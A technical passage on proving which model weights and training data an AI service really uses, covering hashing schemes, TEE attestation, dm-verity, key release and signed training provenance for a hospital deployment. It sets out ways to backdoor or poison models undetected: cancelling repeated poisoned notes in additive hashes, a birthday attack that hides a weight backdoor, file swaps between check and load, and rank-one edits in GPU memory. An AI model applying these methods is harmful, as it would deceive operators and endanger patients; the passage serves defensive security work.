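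Facebook had used this method to keep copies of a database consistent. *Securing Update Propagation with Homomorphic Hashing* (Lewi, Kim and colleagues, 2019) describes the version that Sentry follows. Facebook's *Open-sourcing homomorphic hashing to secure update propagation* (2019) explains that when a row changes, a server subtracts the old row's digest from the total and adds the new one's. The publisher signs only the total, so a server that has missed many updates can apply them all and check one signature.

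Suppose two clinics, North and South, each contribute two notes to the hospital's training data. In this toy version, each digest has three components and the sums are modulo 16. North's notes have digests A = (9, 14, 3) and B = (12, 5, 10). Their ordinary sum is (21, 19, 13), so North signs (5, 3, 13). South's notes have digests C = (4, 7, 15) and D = (2, 11, 6), so South signs (6, 2, 5).

If North's second patient later withdraws permission, the clinic subtracts B from its total. That gives (−7, −2, 3), or (9, 14, 3) modulo 16, which is the digest of the remaining note. North then signs the new total.

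### Data from several sources

The hospital merges and shuffles the notes from both clinics before training. Each note carries a source label, and Gan and Ghodsi keep a running sum for each source as the batches reach the GPU. If the first batch contains D and A, and the second contains B and C, the sums develop like this:

| Stage | North's sum | South's sum |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
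| After batch 1 (D and A) | (9, 14, 3) | (2, 11, 6) |
| After batch 2 (B and C) | (5, 3, 13) | (6, 2, 5) |
| Total signed by the clinic | (5, 3, 13) | (6, 2, 5) |

Both sums match, so the hospital can verify each clinic's signature even though no batch came from a single clinic. If an attacker relabelled one of South's notes as North's, both sums would be wrong. The hospital no longer needs to keep each clinic's export as a separate file, which solves part of the problem with merged datasets described in the previous section.

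Gan and Ghodsi tested the method on the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, and on 40,000 text examples from HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. Sentry's whole data pipeline, including loading and preparation, was up to 27 times faster than the CPU version for images and up to 10 times faster for text. The hashing and signature checks took 13% of the pipeline's time for images and 5% for text with batches of 32 examples. On the CPU, they took 41% for images and 76% for text.

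With batches of 512, Gan and Ghodsi report that the checks took 15% and 7% of pipeline time. They describe this as a fall, but both numbers are higher than Sentry's at the smaller batch size, so it is not entirely clear which pipeline they mean. If the figures are Sentry's, its checks took between 5% and 15% of pipeline time. Increasing the number of sources from one to 128 made authentication only 15% slower, and checking all 128 signatures took 128 milliseconds.

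The tests used GPUDirect Storage in a compatibility mode that still sends data through CPU memory. This doesn't weaken the check, because the GPU hashes the data after it arrives. But nobody has yet measured Sentry with the direct route that partly motivated its design. Loading took up to 84% of the pipeline's time, so a faster route would shorten the total and make hashing a larger share of it.

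### What a matching total can miss

The hospital can't compare the totals until the last batch has passed through the GPU. If an attacker has altered one note, the model will already have trained on it by the time the mismatch appears. The total doesn't show which note was wrong. The hospital would have to discard the result and return to an earlier copy of the model, so it should hold back every version until the check is complete. If the model answers live requests, clinicians would read the answers before a check at the end of the day could fail.

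Training software can also make the check fail by accident. Some programs drop the last batch if it is not full, and others stop early when the model no longer improves. The total then does not match, even though every note was genuine.

A signed list of individual digests would let the hospital catch a bad note sooner. If the hospital verified the list's signature before training, it could check each note's digest against the list as the note arrived and reject any mismatch before the model learned from it. The running total would then be needed only to show that nothing was missing or repeated. Gan and Ghodsi assume such a list when they estimate storage overhead, and find that it adds 6.5% to the size of CIFAR-10 and 5% to that of HellaSwag.

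The order of the examples affects the trained weights, but a sum that ignores order can't authenticate it. Someone who controlled the shuffle could put all of one clinic's notes at the end, where they might influence the finished model more, and neither total would change. If the order matters to an auditor, the hospital has to record it separately, for instance by signing the random seed that produced the shuffle.

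Labels are another weak point. Sentry stores a digest with each data point, but Gan and Ghodsi describe the digest as covering only the raw data. An attacker could then swap the labels "pneumonia" and "normal" in a set of chest X-rays, and the total would still match. The simplest fix is to hash each label together with its data.

Lossy formats such as JPEG are also a problem, because the digest comes from the data before compression and the decompressed image differs slightly from the original. A provider would have to hash the decompressed image instead, and the user's software would have to reproduce that image exactly.

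Repeated examples can cancel out. In the toy version, 16 copies of any note add zero to the total, because 16 times any whole number is a multiple of 16. Sentry's components have 16 bits, so an attacker could add 65,536 copies of one poisoned note without changing the total. Facebook promises only that nobody can feasibly find two different *sets* with the same digest, and a set contains each item once.

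An attacker needs only half as many copies if every component of the note's digest is even. With Sentry's 32 components, one note in 2³², or about 4.3 billion, has such a digest. The attacker can keep changing a word or a space until they find one, which should not take long on a GPU.

To prevent this, the provider should sign the number of examples along with the total, and the user should count the examples. Facebook also hashes each database row together with its row number, so that identical rows have different digests. The hospital could number its notes too, but it would have to reject repeated numbers, because 65,536 copies of a note with the same number still cancel out.

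### A 64-byte total

Sentry's lattice digest is 64 bytes long, twice the length of a SHA-256 digest, but it is probably much weaker. Gan and Ghodsi cite Folly, Meta's code library, as their model. Facebook uses digests of 2,048 bytes, divided into 1,024 components of 16 bits. Meta (2025) estimates in Folly's documentation that this length provides "over 200 bits of security", meaning that an attack would take more than 2²⁰⁰ steps. Folly requires at least 1,000 components, but Sentry's 64 bytes hold only 32.

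The length matters because sums are easier to attack than ordinary hashes. An attacker can use the generalised birthday method:

1. Insert a backdoor into the model, which changes its total.
2. Prepare many harmless variants of each remaining block, for example by changing the least significant bits of some weights.
3. Combine the lists of variants in pairs, keeping only combinations that bring part of the total back to the signed value.
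4. Repeat with the surviving combinations until the whole total matches.

With 2ᵏ blocks to vary, matching a total of *b* bits takes roughly 2 to the power of *k* + *b*/(*k* + 1) steps. GPT2-XL has about a million blocks, so *k* is 20, and a 64-byte total has 512 bits. The exponent is therefore 20 + 512/21, or about 44. At the A6000's estimated speed, one card could compute 2⁴⁴ block hashes in less than a month. For Facebook's 16,384 bits, the formula's lowest possible exponent is 255, which is consistent with Meta's estimate.

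This calculation applies a general method and has not been demonstrated as an attack on Sentry. *Cryptanalysis of the Algorand Subset-Sum Hash Function* (Khovratovich, 2022) analysed another additive hash with a 512-bit output by the same approach, so the concern is plausible. Counting the examples would not help, because the attacker replaces blocks or notes without adding any. The calculation does not apply to Sentry's Merkle trees.

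A longer total would fix the problem. *SIMD-0215*, a proposal for the Solana blockchain, keeps all 2,048 bytes of the total while adding, then produces a 32-byte result for convenience. Sentry could do the same for datasets with little extra memory, since even 128 running totals would take up only 256 KB. Producing longer digests would slow the hashing, however. BLAKE2b, the underlying hash function, processes 128 bytes at a time, so an 8,192-byte block takes 64 steps, and extending the block's digest to 2,048 bytes would add about 32 more.

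Sentry also offers lattice hashing for models. Its GPU version was 5 to 500 times faster than a CPU version that Gan and Ghodsi wrote for comparison. In the per-layer method, the GPU can add small layers to the total while still working on large ones, which saved 5% to 41% of the time.

Because order matters for weights, Gan and Ghodsi say they hash each block together with its position, but their pseudocode for the faster per-layer version uses the layer number instead. Anyone who implemented the pseudocode literally would fail to detect an attacker who swapped two blocks within a layer. Merkle hashing has neither this risk nor the short total, so it is the better choice for the hospital's weights.

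### Intel's framework

Spoczynski and Melara point out that Sentry does not attest the computation, which leaves signing exposed to attacks between the CPU and the GPU. Their design, published the same month, would put hashing, signing and the running model inside one boundary protected by Intel TDX. They list GPU hashing, faster verification and PyTorch integration as available now, but list hardware attestation and tamper-proof verification only under future hardware with TDX Connect. So for now, their framework has the same main limitation as Sentry.

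The software computes SHA-256 and SHA-384 on Intel's Xe GPUs. Spoczynski and Melara wrote it in SYCL, a programming standard that also works on other makers' chips, while Sentry supports only NVIDIA's. Much of the code speeds up hashing by processing many models at once. One mode handles batches of 8 to 64 models, another handles larger batches, and a third computes two hashes side by side. This would help a company that checks thousands of fine-tuned variants, but the hospital has one large model and would benefit only if the software split it into pieces and hashed them as a tree.

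Spoczynski and Melara say that their method adds less than a millisecond per gigabyte. The GPU has to read every byte to hash it, so this would require memory that delivers more than 1,000 GB per second, even if the hashing itself took no time. They cite 3,000 GB per second for high-end GPUs, which would be enough to read a gigabyte in a third of a millisecond. However, their sources for that figure describe NVIDIA's data-centre cards, and they optimised their code for Intel GPUs. Sentry's A6000, at 768 GB per second, would need 1.3 milliseconds just to read a gigabyte.

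Hashing also takes time. Spoczynski and Melara count about 64 operations for each 64-byte block of SHA-256, but those are rounds, each with many additions, rotations and other operations. If the weights start in CPU memory, they also have to cross the PCIe link, which takes about 31 milliseconds per gigabyte at Spoczynski and Melara's figure of 32 GB per second for PCIe 5.0.

Their results do not support the claim either. They conclude that verifying a 100 GB model takes seconds instead of minutes, but at less than a millisecond per gigabyte, it would take under a tenth of a second. Their scaling results are mostly qualitative, such as near-linear gains until the GPU is handling 100 to 1,000 models at once. The table compares the speeds and what each would mean for the hospital, excluding the time to load the weights.

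| Source of the figure | Method | GB per second | Time for 140 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan and Ghodsi | CPU, slowest hash | 0.33 | 7 minutes |
| Spoczynski and Melara | CPU, SHA-256 (estimate) | 1.4 to 2.8 | 50 to 100 seconds |
| Khuong | CPU, BLAKE3 at its peak | 5.5 | 25 seconds |
| Gan and Ghodsi | A6000, SHA3 tree (derived) | about 90 | 1.6 seconds |
| Spoczynski and Melara | GPU, claimed | over 1,000 | under 0.14 seconds |

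Hashing 100 GB in "seconds" is plausible and would be fast enough for the hospital. The claim of less than a millisecond needs a measurement with the GPU, hash function and model size specified.

### Checking one copy and loading another

A central reason Spoczynski and Melara give for hashing on the GPU is the gap between checking data and using it, but their example PyTorch code leaves this gap open. The code reads the model file, sends its contents to the GPU for hashing and then tells PyTorch to load the model from the same path on disk. An attacker could replace the file between the two reads, so that the original passes the check but PyTorch loads the altered model. The code for saving a model has a similar gap, because it writes the file to disk and then reads it back to calculate the digest it signs.

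The loading example also marks the model as verified as soon as it has a digest, without comparing that digest with an expected value. It checks signatures only if the user supplies keys. Spoczynski and Melara show only the main parts of the program, so the full version may be stricter, but a hospital that copied the example could end up accepting any model.

In their method for models too large for the GPU's memory, the GPU loads one piece of the model, hashes it, frees the memory and moves on to the next. By the time it has the final digest, most of the model is no longer on the GPU. The software has to load it again before running it, and this second copy needs its own check. Sentry's approach is safer because it hashes the weights where the GPU will use them, and the model can start as soon as the digest matches.

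Hashing in GPU memory also makes repeated checks practical. One of Spoczynski and Melara's example commands verifies a running model every 30 seconds. If the hospital's eight GPUs each held an eighth of the weights and hashed at the speed estimated for the A6000, each check would take about 0.2 seconds, or less than 1% of the GPUs' time. The hospital could then detect a flipped bit like the ones in *GPUHammer* within about half a minute, although clinicians might already have received answers from the damaged model.

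## Linking a signed model to the machine that serves it

The hospital can now attest a rented server, check a developer's signature and hash 140 GB of weights within seconds. Microsoft (2026) similarly advises companies that run AI on equipment outside their control to attest the running software, verify where models came from, and release sensitive files only to trusted environments. A dishonest operator could still serve the wrong model if nothing ties these checks together, because the attestation report covers only the software that started and the signature covers only the model file.

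To close this gap, the hardware has to measure the software that checks the weights, and that software has to refuse to serve the model if the check fails. Small departures from this rule make the check worthless. If the operator's staff check the signature before they start the virtual machine, the hospital has to trust that they did. If measured software runs the check but only logs a warning when it fails, a backdoored model will run under the same measurements as the genuine one. If the software reads the expected digest from a file that the operator can edit, the operator can change the digest to match the wrong model.

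If the software won't serve a model that fails the check, the hospital doesn't need a separate report of the result. The startup measurements are the same whether the check later passes or fails, but a machine whose model failed would never answer a request.

### Naming the weights before they load

Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs models inside TEEs, has a tool called Modelwrap that commits a machine to particular weights before it reads them. Tinfoil built it because customers of hosted models often can't tell whether they are getting the published weights or a cheaper version, such as one with the numbers rounded to fewer bits. The process has four steps:

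1. Modelwrap downloads one exact version of a model from Hugging Face, compares the files with the hub's checksums and arranges the folder in a standard way.
2. It packs the folder into a read-only disk image, divides the image into 4 KB blocks and builds a Merkle tree over them.
3. Tinfoil puts the tree's root digest on the kernel command line, a line of settings that Linux receives when it starts. The TEE's measurements cover this line, so a different root digest produces a different attestation report.
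4. When the serving program reads the weights, a part of the Linux kernel called dm-verity hashes each block and checks it against the root. If a block doesn't match, the program gets a read error instead of the data.

Android phones have checked their system software this way since 2013. The method suits model weights because, like an operating system image, they are large and need not change while in use. The serving program needs no modification because the kernel does all the checking.

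Each 4 KB block of dm-verity's tree holds 128 digests. The hospital's model has about 34 million blocks, whose digests fill 267,000 tree blocks. The next levels of the tree have about 2,100 blocks, then 17, then one. Checking a block of weights takes at most five hashes, and usually fewer because the kernel keeps checked tree blocks in memory. The tree adds about 0.8% to the size of the image, or 1.1 GB for the hospital. Tinfoil needed about four minutes to build a 183 GB image, so the hospital's would take about three. Reading the weights from a fast disk took roughly 80% longer with the checks on.

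Tinfoil considered putting the weights inside the virtual machine's image, but that would require a separate image for every model. It also rejected relying on a signature check alone, because a malicious hypervisor could alter the disk after the check. With dm-verity, the kernel checks the data as it arrives, so it can detect changes wherever the operator stores the image and whenever they alter it. The hospital should make sure the measured settings don't include a dm-verity option that checks each block only the first time it is read, because a later read could then return altered data.

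The kernel compares the blocks with the root digest, and the hospital compares the measurements with reference values it calculated itself. For a public model, anyone can confirm the root by downloading the same version and running Modelwrap.

An attacker could still get the wrong root into the configuration. Hugging Face's checksums show only that the download matches the copy on the hub. If somebody has replaced that copy, Modelwrap will commit to the replacement. The hospital should therefore check the developer's OMS signature before it builds the image. It can't compare the OMS root digest with the dm-verity root directly, because the disk image also contains the layout of the file system. A trusted build step therefore has to check the OMS digest and record the dm-verity root.

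The serving program could also change the model after reading it correctly. Many serving programs can round weights as they load them, or add an adapter, a small extra set of weights that modifies a model's behaviour. Every block on disk would still pass its integrity check, but the GPU would run a different model. The settings that control these features need to be in the measured configuration, and the program must not be able to fetch other weights from the network.

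### Reporting the weights after they load

In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) instead have the software load a model first and then sign a statement identifying the weights it received. They designed the system for several parties who want to ask a language model about private documents without showing the documents to each other. Each party wants proof of which model handled its data.

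At startup, measured code inside the TEE hashes the weights and signs the digest together with a nonce from the verifier:

σ_model = Sign(Hash(weights), nonce)

It signs a similar digest of each private input, σ_input. When the model produces an answer, the code signs a statement that connects everything:

σ_answer = Sign(Hash(system prompt, σ_input, σ_model, answer), nonce)

A user can check that an answer came from a particular model with a particular system prompt without seeing the other parties' data. The system prompt is worth checking because an operator using the genuine weights could still change the answers by changing the prompt.

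The code creates a signing key inside the TEE, has the hardware attest it once, and uses it to sign later statements, because requesting a new hardware signature every time would be slow. Where several parties share a batch of requests, a single signature can cover the root of a Merkle tree with one leaf per party.

Duddu and He tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on an H100 in confidential mode, with an Intel TDX virtual machine. Hashing the weights took between 58 and 65 seconds. If the models used 16 bits per parameter, the rate was about 0.27 GB per second, and the hospital's 140 GB model would take nearly nine minutes. The CPU estimates in the previous section were several times faster, so the implementation could probably be improved. The test machine had 128 GB of CPU memory, too little to hold the hospital's model. For inputs too large to keep in memory, Duddu and He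 suggest checking each piece against the digest when the software reads it, as dm-verity does for a disk.

Their design is more flexible than Modelwrap because the same virtual machine can load any model without changing its startup measurements. Each answer also carries evidence of which model produced it. But the signed statement doesn't stop the wrong model from running. If the operator loads a backdoored copy, the code will sign that copy's digest, and only a user who compares it with the correct digest will notice. The hospital would need its own program to compare the digests and discard the answer if they differ.

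The software should also hash the copy of the model in protected memory that it then sends to the GPU, to avoid the double read in Spoczynski and Melara's example.

Duddu and He write that tampering with the model invalidates the later statements, but this is true only of changes made before the hash. Their code hashes the weights once and reuses the digest for every answer, so if somebody altered the weights in GPU memory afterwards, all the signatures would still be valid.

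### Sending a key only to an approved machine

Encryption lets the model's owner control which machines can load it. In the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the owner encrypts the weights with a data key, then encrypts the data key with a second key that stays in a key service. The exchange works like this:

1. The operator copies the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key to the server and starts the loader inside a TEE.
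2. The loader creates a temporary key pair and obtains an attestation report that includes the public key.
3. It sends the report and the encrypted data key to the key service.
4. The key service checks the report against its policy. If the loader is an approved one, the service decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the loader's temporary public key and sends it back.
5. The loader decrypts the data key and then the weights.

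The operator carries all these messages but can't read the data key, because the temporary private key never leaves the TEE.

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, part of a reference architecture for confidential virtual machines, divides the work similarly. The model provider encrypts the weights and decides which measurements are acceptable. A key-release authority holds the reference values and enforces that policy. The customer controls which data goes in and what the application may log. The platform operator starts the machine and keeps it available, but never receives the keys.

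The key service is an attractive target in both designs. A cloud provider's own key service is the easiest to use, but an attacker who takes over the hospital's cloud administrator account could edit the policy and obtain the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two alternatives. The hospital could run the service on its own machine, but it would then have to protect the keys and verify attestation reports correctly itself. It could also run the service inside a TEE, which would protect the keys better but be harder to build.

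The hospital also has to keep the policy up to date. If researchers find a flaw in an old loader, the hospital has to remove that loader's measurement from the list. Otherwise an attacker could start the old version, obtain the key legitimately and then exploit the flaw to extract the weights.

### Why a released key does not identify the model

Key release protects the owner's weights from unapproved machines. It gives a user no evidence of which weights a machine decrypted.

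Suppose a company offers a discharge-note model to many hospitals and encrypts two versions of it, the full model and a cheaper one with rounded weights. Both run on the same general-purpose loader, so they produce the same measurements, and a hospital that attests the service receives a valid report in either case. NVIDIA's architecture keeps the unencrypted weights from the customer, so the hospital can't hash them itself. Its threat model also explicitly excludes malicious virtual machine images from the model provider.

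A hospital that owns its model is in a better position, but the operator may still be able to mislead it. If the hospital encrypts its March and June versions with the same data key, the operator can replace the June file with the March one, and the loader will decrypt it without an error. Using a new key for each version prevents this, provided the loader also detects altered ciphertext. Tinfoil suggests dm-crypt, Linux's disk encryption, for private weights. In its usual mode, dm-crypt hides data but doesn't detect changes. The operator could alter one 16-byte block of ciphertext and scramble eight 16-bit weights without triggering a decryption error, so dm-crypt needs dm-verity alongside it.

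If the loader also accepts unencrypted weights, the operator can bypass the key service by supplying a different model in plaintext, which needs no key. The patient notes could remain confidential while the clinicians received drafts from the wrong model.

Adding the model's digest to the policy solves these problems. The hospital releases the key only to a virtual machine whose measured configuration includes the right root digest and requires dm-verity. The table compares the three designs when each is used alone.

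| Design | What it records | Who compares it with what | Where a swap could still occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelwrap | Root digest of the weight image, in the startup measurements | The kernel compares blocks with the root. The user compares the measurements with reference values. | When choosing the root, through unmeasured settings, or in GPU memory |
| Trusted Model Environment | Digest of the weights, hashed at startup and signed into later statements | The user compares the signed digest with the expected one. | Between hashing and loading, if the software reads the file twice, or in GPU memory |
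| Key release | Measurements of the loader | The key service compares the measurements with its policy. | Wherever the loader accepts another model, and in GPU memory |

### Cohere's deployment

Cohere sells a confidential version of Model Vault, its model-hosting service, that automates many of these checks. Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* describes a proxy, a small program that runs on the customer's side and handles every connection. The proxy fetches the service's public encryption key and the attestation evidence. It confirms that the evidence is genuine and recent, that the measured software matches an approved policy, and that the key belongs to the attested TEE. If any check fails, the proxy blocks the connection and sends no data.

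The proxy encrypts each request with the attested key, so an attacker who diverted the ordinary TLS connection would receive only ciphertext. An extra encryption layer like this could have protected users from the diversion attack described in the section on attestation.

The customer relies on different parties depending on the processor. On AMD servers, the proxy sends its own nonce, checks the processor's report against AMD's certificates and uses NVIDIA's service to check the GPU. On Intel servers, Intel's attestation service makes the comparison and issues a token that is valid for a few minutes. The proxy checks Intel's signature on the token, so the customer has to trust that Intel's service worked correctly. Outdated firmware on an Intel server produces only a warning, and a hospital might want a stricter rule.

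For AMD servers, Cohere signs each release of its policies with Sigstore and records the signature in the public Rekor log. A customer can compare the published policy's digest with that of the policy used to check its own deployment. This makes it harder for Cohere, or an intruder at Cohere, to secretly approve different software for one customer. Cohere's app also shows a green shield when attestation passes, but Cohere warns customers not to rely on it because nothing ties the shield to their actual connection.

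Cohere uses dm-verity to protect the operating system's files. On AMD servers, one measurement covers the kernel command line, which contains the root digest of those files. The guide also describes measurements of the approved containers and their configuration and, on Intel servers, measurements of the software that runs the model. It lists no separate digest for the weights. The measurements could still cover them if the weights are inside a measured image or if a measured configuration file includes their digest. A hospital considering the service should ask Cohere which published value would change if someone replaced a single weight file.

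### Sentry on a confidential GPU

Sentry, which hashes weights in GPU memory, should in principle work on a confidential GPU, because its hash programs are ordinary CUDA programs and confidential mode lets these read protected GPU memory. The GPU would return a 32-byte digest through an encrypted copy, and measured software in the virtual machine would compare the digest with the signed value. But Gan and Ghodsi tested Sentry on an A6000 and an A100, both pre-Hopper GPUs with no confidential mode, so their results don't show whether this would work or how fast it would be.

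One of Sentry's main advantages, checking data sent straight from disk to the GPU, doesn't apply to today's confidential GPUs because the data has to pass through CPU memory, as it did in Gan and Ghodsi's own tests. The CPU reads the weights into the virtual machine's private memory, decrypts them, encrypts them again for the GPU and puts them in the staging buffer. Since the CPU already processes every byte, hashing the weights there adds work but no extra data transfer.

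The weights are also harder to alter unnoticed between the check and their use. The host can't silently alter the virtual machine's private memory if the TEE works as intended, and the authentication tags reveal any change on the way to the GPU. Software inside the virtual machine could still alter the weights by mistake or on purpose.

Trusted direct I/O could change this balance, since the CPU would no longer have to encrypt the weights a second time. If later systems also let a disk send data straight to a confidential GPU, Sentry would be a good fit, because the operator controls the disk and the GPU would have to check the data itself.

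For now, GPU hashing is more useful for checking the model again after it has loaded. It can also work when a model is split across eight GPUs and no GPU holds the same blocks that the developer hashed. After dm-verity has checked the files and the serving program has divided the weights, measured software could have each GPU hash its share and keep the eight digests as a baseline, which the developer wouldn't have to sign. The software should keep any signing key in the virtual machine instead of copying it to the GPU as Sentry does, since the GPU only needs to return digests.

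### Changes after the check

None of the three designs fully protects the weights from changes once they are in GPU memory. Rowhammer attacks such as GPUHammer can flip individual bits there, sometimes despite error correction.

The hospital is less exposed than some GPU users, because the attacker has to run a program on the same GPU, and all eight of the hospital's GPUs belong to its own virtual machine. The H100 and B200 also use a different type of memory from the A6000 that GPUHammer targeted. However, confidential mode alone wouldn't stop a bit flip, because the attack disturbs memory cells without accessing them. Ordinary hardware faults can also flip bits.

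On 29 October 2026, the security company Eclypsium, in partnership with NVIDIA, published research on deliberate changes to AI models. 商傳媒's *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人* (2026) describes two demonstrations. In one, the researchers remotely altered a model's weights so that it gave a higher probability of China invading Taiwan. In the other, an altered model produced advice that a patient with chest pain should stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. Eclypsium said that such attacks take less than a minute and that users notice nothing.

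Eclypsium calls the problem an "integrity gap" between the trusted file that was loaded and the state that produces the answers (quoted in International Business Times, *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure and turn chatbots*, 2026). *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) reports that the easiest target is the machine that runs the model, including its operating system kernel and graphics drivers. Attackers can also get in through memory controllers, management processors and other devices.

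NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew of these scenarios and that strong memory access protections block such attacks. This fits what Gu and colleagues found on the H100 for attacks from the host, where a firewall blocks the host's access to protected GPU memory. The reply is weaker for attacks through the kernel or graphics driver inside the confidential virtual machine, because both have legitimate access to the GPU. Attestation can show that both were the approved versions at startup, but not that nobody has exploited a bug in them since.

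A malicious software library inside the virtual machine would have the same access. Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026), in *Hands Off*, demonstrated an attack in which a Python module rewrites a model's weights in GPU memory. They used rank-one model editing, a technique that researchers developed to change individual facts in a language model. It adds the product of two vectors to one of the model's weight matrices:

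W′ = W + uvᵀ

In Llama 3.1 70B, each layer has a matrix of 8,192 by 28,672 weights, or about 235 million. The vectors *u* and *v* together have only 36,864 numbers, which take up 74 KB at 16 bits each. A small module could therefore carry an edit that changes millions of weights, and the model file on disk would still match its signature.

Stojaczyk and Tinoco work for Stealthium, which sells a sensor that links each program on the GPU to the Python code that launched it. They report that the sensor detected the attack in their lab, and they are developing a way to detect the changed weights directly. Even without such a sensor, the hospital can reduce the risk by putting only reviewed libraries in its measured image, making that image read-only, and preventing the server from installing anything after it starts.

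It can also hash all the weights every 30 seconds or so, which would take very little of the hospital GPUs' time. *AttestLLM* (2025), a design for language models on personal devices, instead checks a sample of the model's layers each time. Sampling saves work on a slow device but can take a long time to find a small change. If an attacker has altered one layer out of 80 and each check covers one randomly chosen layer, finding the change with 95% probability takes 238 checks, or about two hours at one check every 30 seconds.

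Even a complete check can miss a temporary change. An attacker who knows the schedule could alter the weights just after one check and restore them before the next, so the software should vary the timing. The software also can't reliably catch an attacker who controls the virtual machine, because that attacker could make it return the stored digests without hashing anything. Repeated hashing works best against bit flips, faults and attackers who can reach the weights but not the software that checks them.

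A clinician waiting for a discharge note can tolerate a short delay, so the service could hold each draft until the next check passes. If a bit flipped while the model was generating the draft and stayed flipped, the check would fail and the clinician would never see that draft.

### The hospital's message sequence

The hospital can combine a measured root digest, key release and signed answers in one service. It runs the key service and a gateway on its own premises. The gateway sits between the clinicians and the rented server and makes the checks for them.

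1. **Signed model to build machine.** The hospital's build machine checks the signature on the fine-tuned model. It packs the files into a read-only image, calculates the dm-verity root digest and encrypts the image with a new data key for this version only.
2. **Build machine to key service.** The build machine prepares a virtual machine image whose kernel command line names the root digest. It calculates the expected measurements and sends them to the key service with the data key, the minimum firmware versions and a list of approved processors.
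3. **Hospital to operator.** The operator receives the virtual machine image and the encrypted model, and starts the virtual machine on a server with eight confidential GPUs.
4. **Key service to virtual machine.** The key service sends a nonce. The virtual machine creates two key pairs, one for encryption and one for signing.
5. **Virtual machine to GPUs.** The virtual machine requests an attestation report from each GPU, using the nonce, and checks all eight.
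6. **Virtual machine to key service.** The virtual machine hashes the nonce, its two public keys and the GPU reports together. It puts this digest in the user-data field of a TDX quote and sends the quote to the key service with the keys and reports.
7. **Key service to virtual machine.** The key service checks the certificates, firmware versions, processor, measurements and GPU reports, and recalculates the digest in the user-data field. If everything matches, it encrypts the data key with the virtual machine's public key and sends it.
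8. **Disk to GPUs.** The virtual machine decrypts the model as it reads it, and dm-verity checks every block. The serving program stops if it gets a read error. Otherwise it loads the weights, and each GPU hashes its share to create the baseline.
9. **Virtual machine to gateway.** The gateway sends a new nonce and receives a new quote with the same two public keys. It makes the same checks as the key service before it accepts the keys.
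10. **Gateway to virtual machine.** A clinician asks for a draft. The gateway encrypts the patient's notes with the attested public key and adds a request number.
11. **Virtual machine to gateway.** The model writes the draft, and the virtual machine waits for the next check of the weights. If the digests match the baseline, it signs the request number, the root digest and the digests of the notes, system prompt and draft. It encrypts the draft for the gateway and sends it with the signature.
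12. **Gateway to clinician.** The gateway checks the signature, confirms that the root digest is still on the approved list and shows the draft to the clinician.

If the operator replaces the image on disk, step 8 fails. If the operator also changes the root digest on the command line to match, the measurements change and step 7 fails. Restarting last month's virtual machine with last month's model also fails at step 7, provided the hospital has removed the old measurements from its policy. If the old machine was already running when the hospital withdrew the model, it still has its data key, so the gateway has to reject it at step 9 or 12.

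Releasing a new version means repeating the sequence from step 1, because a new model has a new root digest and therefore new measurements. The hospital can start the new virtual machine beside the old one, switch the gateway over once step 9 succeeds, and then shut down the old machine.

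## Carrying the proof through training, fine-tuning and evaluation

The hospital's message sequence begins with its own signature on the fine-tuned model, because the developer's signature stopped matching when fine-tuning changed the weights. Spoczynski and Melara point out that fine-tuning, pruning and quantisation (storing the weights with fewer bits) each create a new model that somebody has to measure and sign. If the hospital fine-tuned on rented machines, its signature covers whatever files came back from them. The operator could have started from a backdoored base model, or skipped half the notes to save computing time, and the hospital would have signed the result without knowing.

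### One statement for each change to the weights

A machine that trains a model can produce evidence in much the same way as one that serves it. Measured code inside a TEE hashes everything it reads, does its work, hashes the result and signs a statement that lists the digests:

σ_step = Sign(Hash(code), Hash(inputs), Hash(settings), Hash(output), nonce)

The digest of the code comes from the startup measurements. The software supplies the other digests through the user-data field of the attestation report. On Intel TDX this field holds 64 bytes, only enough for two SHA-256 digests, so the software has to hash the whole list, put the result in the field and send the list with the report. A verifier who has reviewed the code can then conclude that this program turned these inputs into this output.

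Suppose the hospital wants to serve a 4-bit version of its model, which would take up about 35 GB instead of 140 GB and fit on one GPU. Its chain would have three statements, shown here with invented digests.

| Statement | Signer | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Developer | None listed | Base model 7c1e…a904 |
| Fine-tuning | Attested training machine | Base model 7c1e…a904, notes 5d20…8b3e, settings e91f…0c47 | Fine-tuned model a6d8…42f1 |
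| Quantisation | Attested quantising machine | Fine-tuned model a6d8…42f1, settings 19c3…77ba | Image of the 4-bit model 4b95…d7c0 |

The hospital checks the chain backwards from the running server. The server's startup measurements identify the image 4b95…d7c0. The quantisation statement links that image to a6d8…42f1. The fine-tuning statement links a6d8…42f1 to the approved notes and to 7c1e…a904, which the developer signed. At each step the hospital also compares the code's measurements with reference values.

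Without the fine-tuning statement, the other two would still be valid, but nothing would connect the developer's model to the one the second machine quantised, so the operator could have trained a backdoored copy on the right notes. Without the quantisation statement, the hospital could prove how it made the 140 GB model but not that the 35 GB model in service came from it. Comparing the files wouldn't help, because quantisation changes almost every byte. Without the developer's signature, the training machine would still correctly record that it started from 7c1e…a904, but the hospital wouldn't know whose model that was.

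These statements have to last longer than a server's attestation. The hospital can send a running server a new nonce every day, but it can't repeat the attestation of a machine that finished training last year. Someone who extracts a signing key, as the TEE.fail researchers did, could later sign a record of a training run that never took place. A transparency log limits this risk if each statement is published as soon as the machine makes it, because a record forged afterwards would have a late timestamp.

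### Laminator's property cards

The accuracy of model cards on hubs depends on the publisher's honesty. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) instead calculates the entries with programs running inside Intel SGX enclaves. One enclave measures how an attribute such as sex is distributed in a dataset, another trains a model, a third measures the model's accuracy, fairness and robustness, and a fourth answers individual queries. Each enclave produces part of a model card, along with a hardware-signed quote.

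The verifier's software joins fragments that contain the same model digest. It also keeps a list of the claims each enclave is approved to certify, so an enclave approved for measuring accuracy can't certify a model's training. A customer could learn from the fragments that a model trained on one dataset scored 81% on another, without seeing the model or the training data. Someone the customer trusts still has to certify that the test data is good.

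Duddu and colleagues ran everything on a server CPU, with six models of 12,290 to 14.7 million parameters. Hashing and attestation added at most 0.32% to training time and 0.35% to the time for accuracy tests. However, one text model with under 2 million parameters took 59 hours to train for five passes over 37,500 film reviews, so training a large language model this way would be far too slow.

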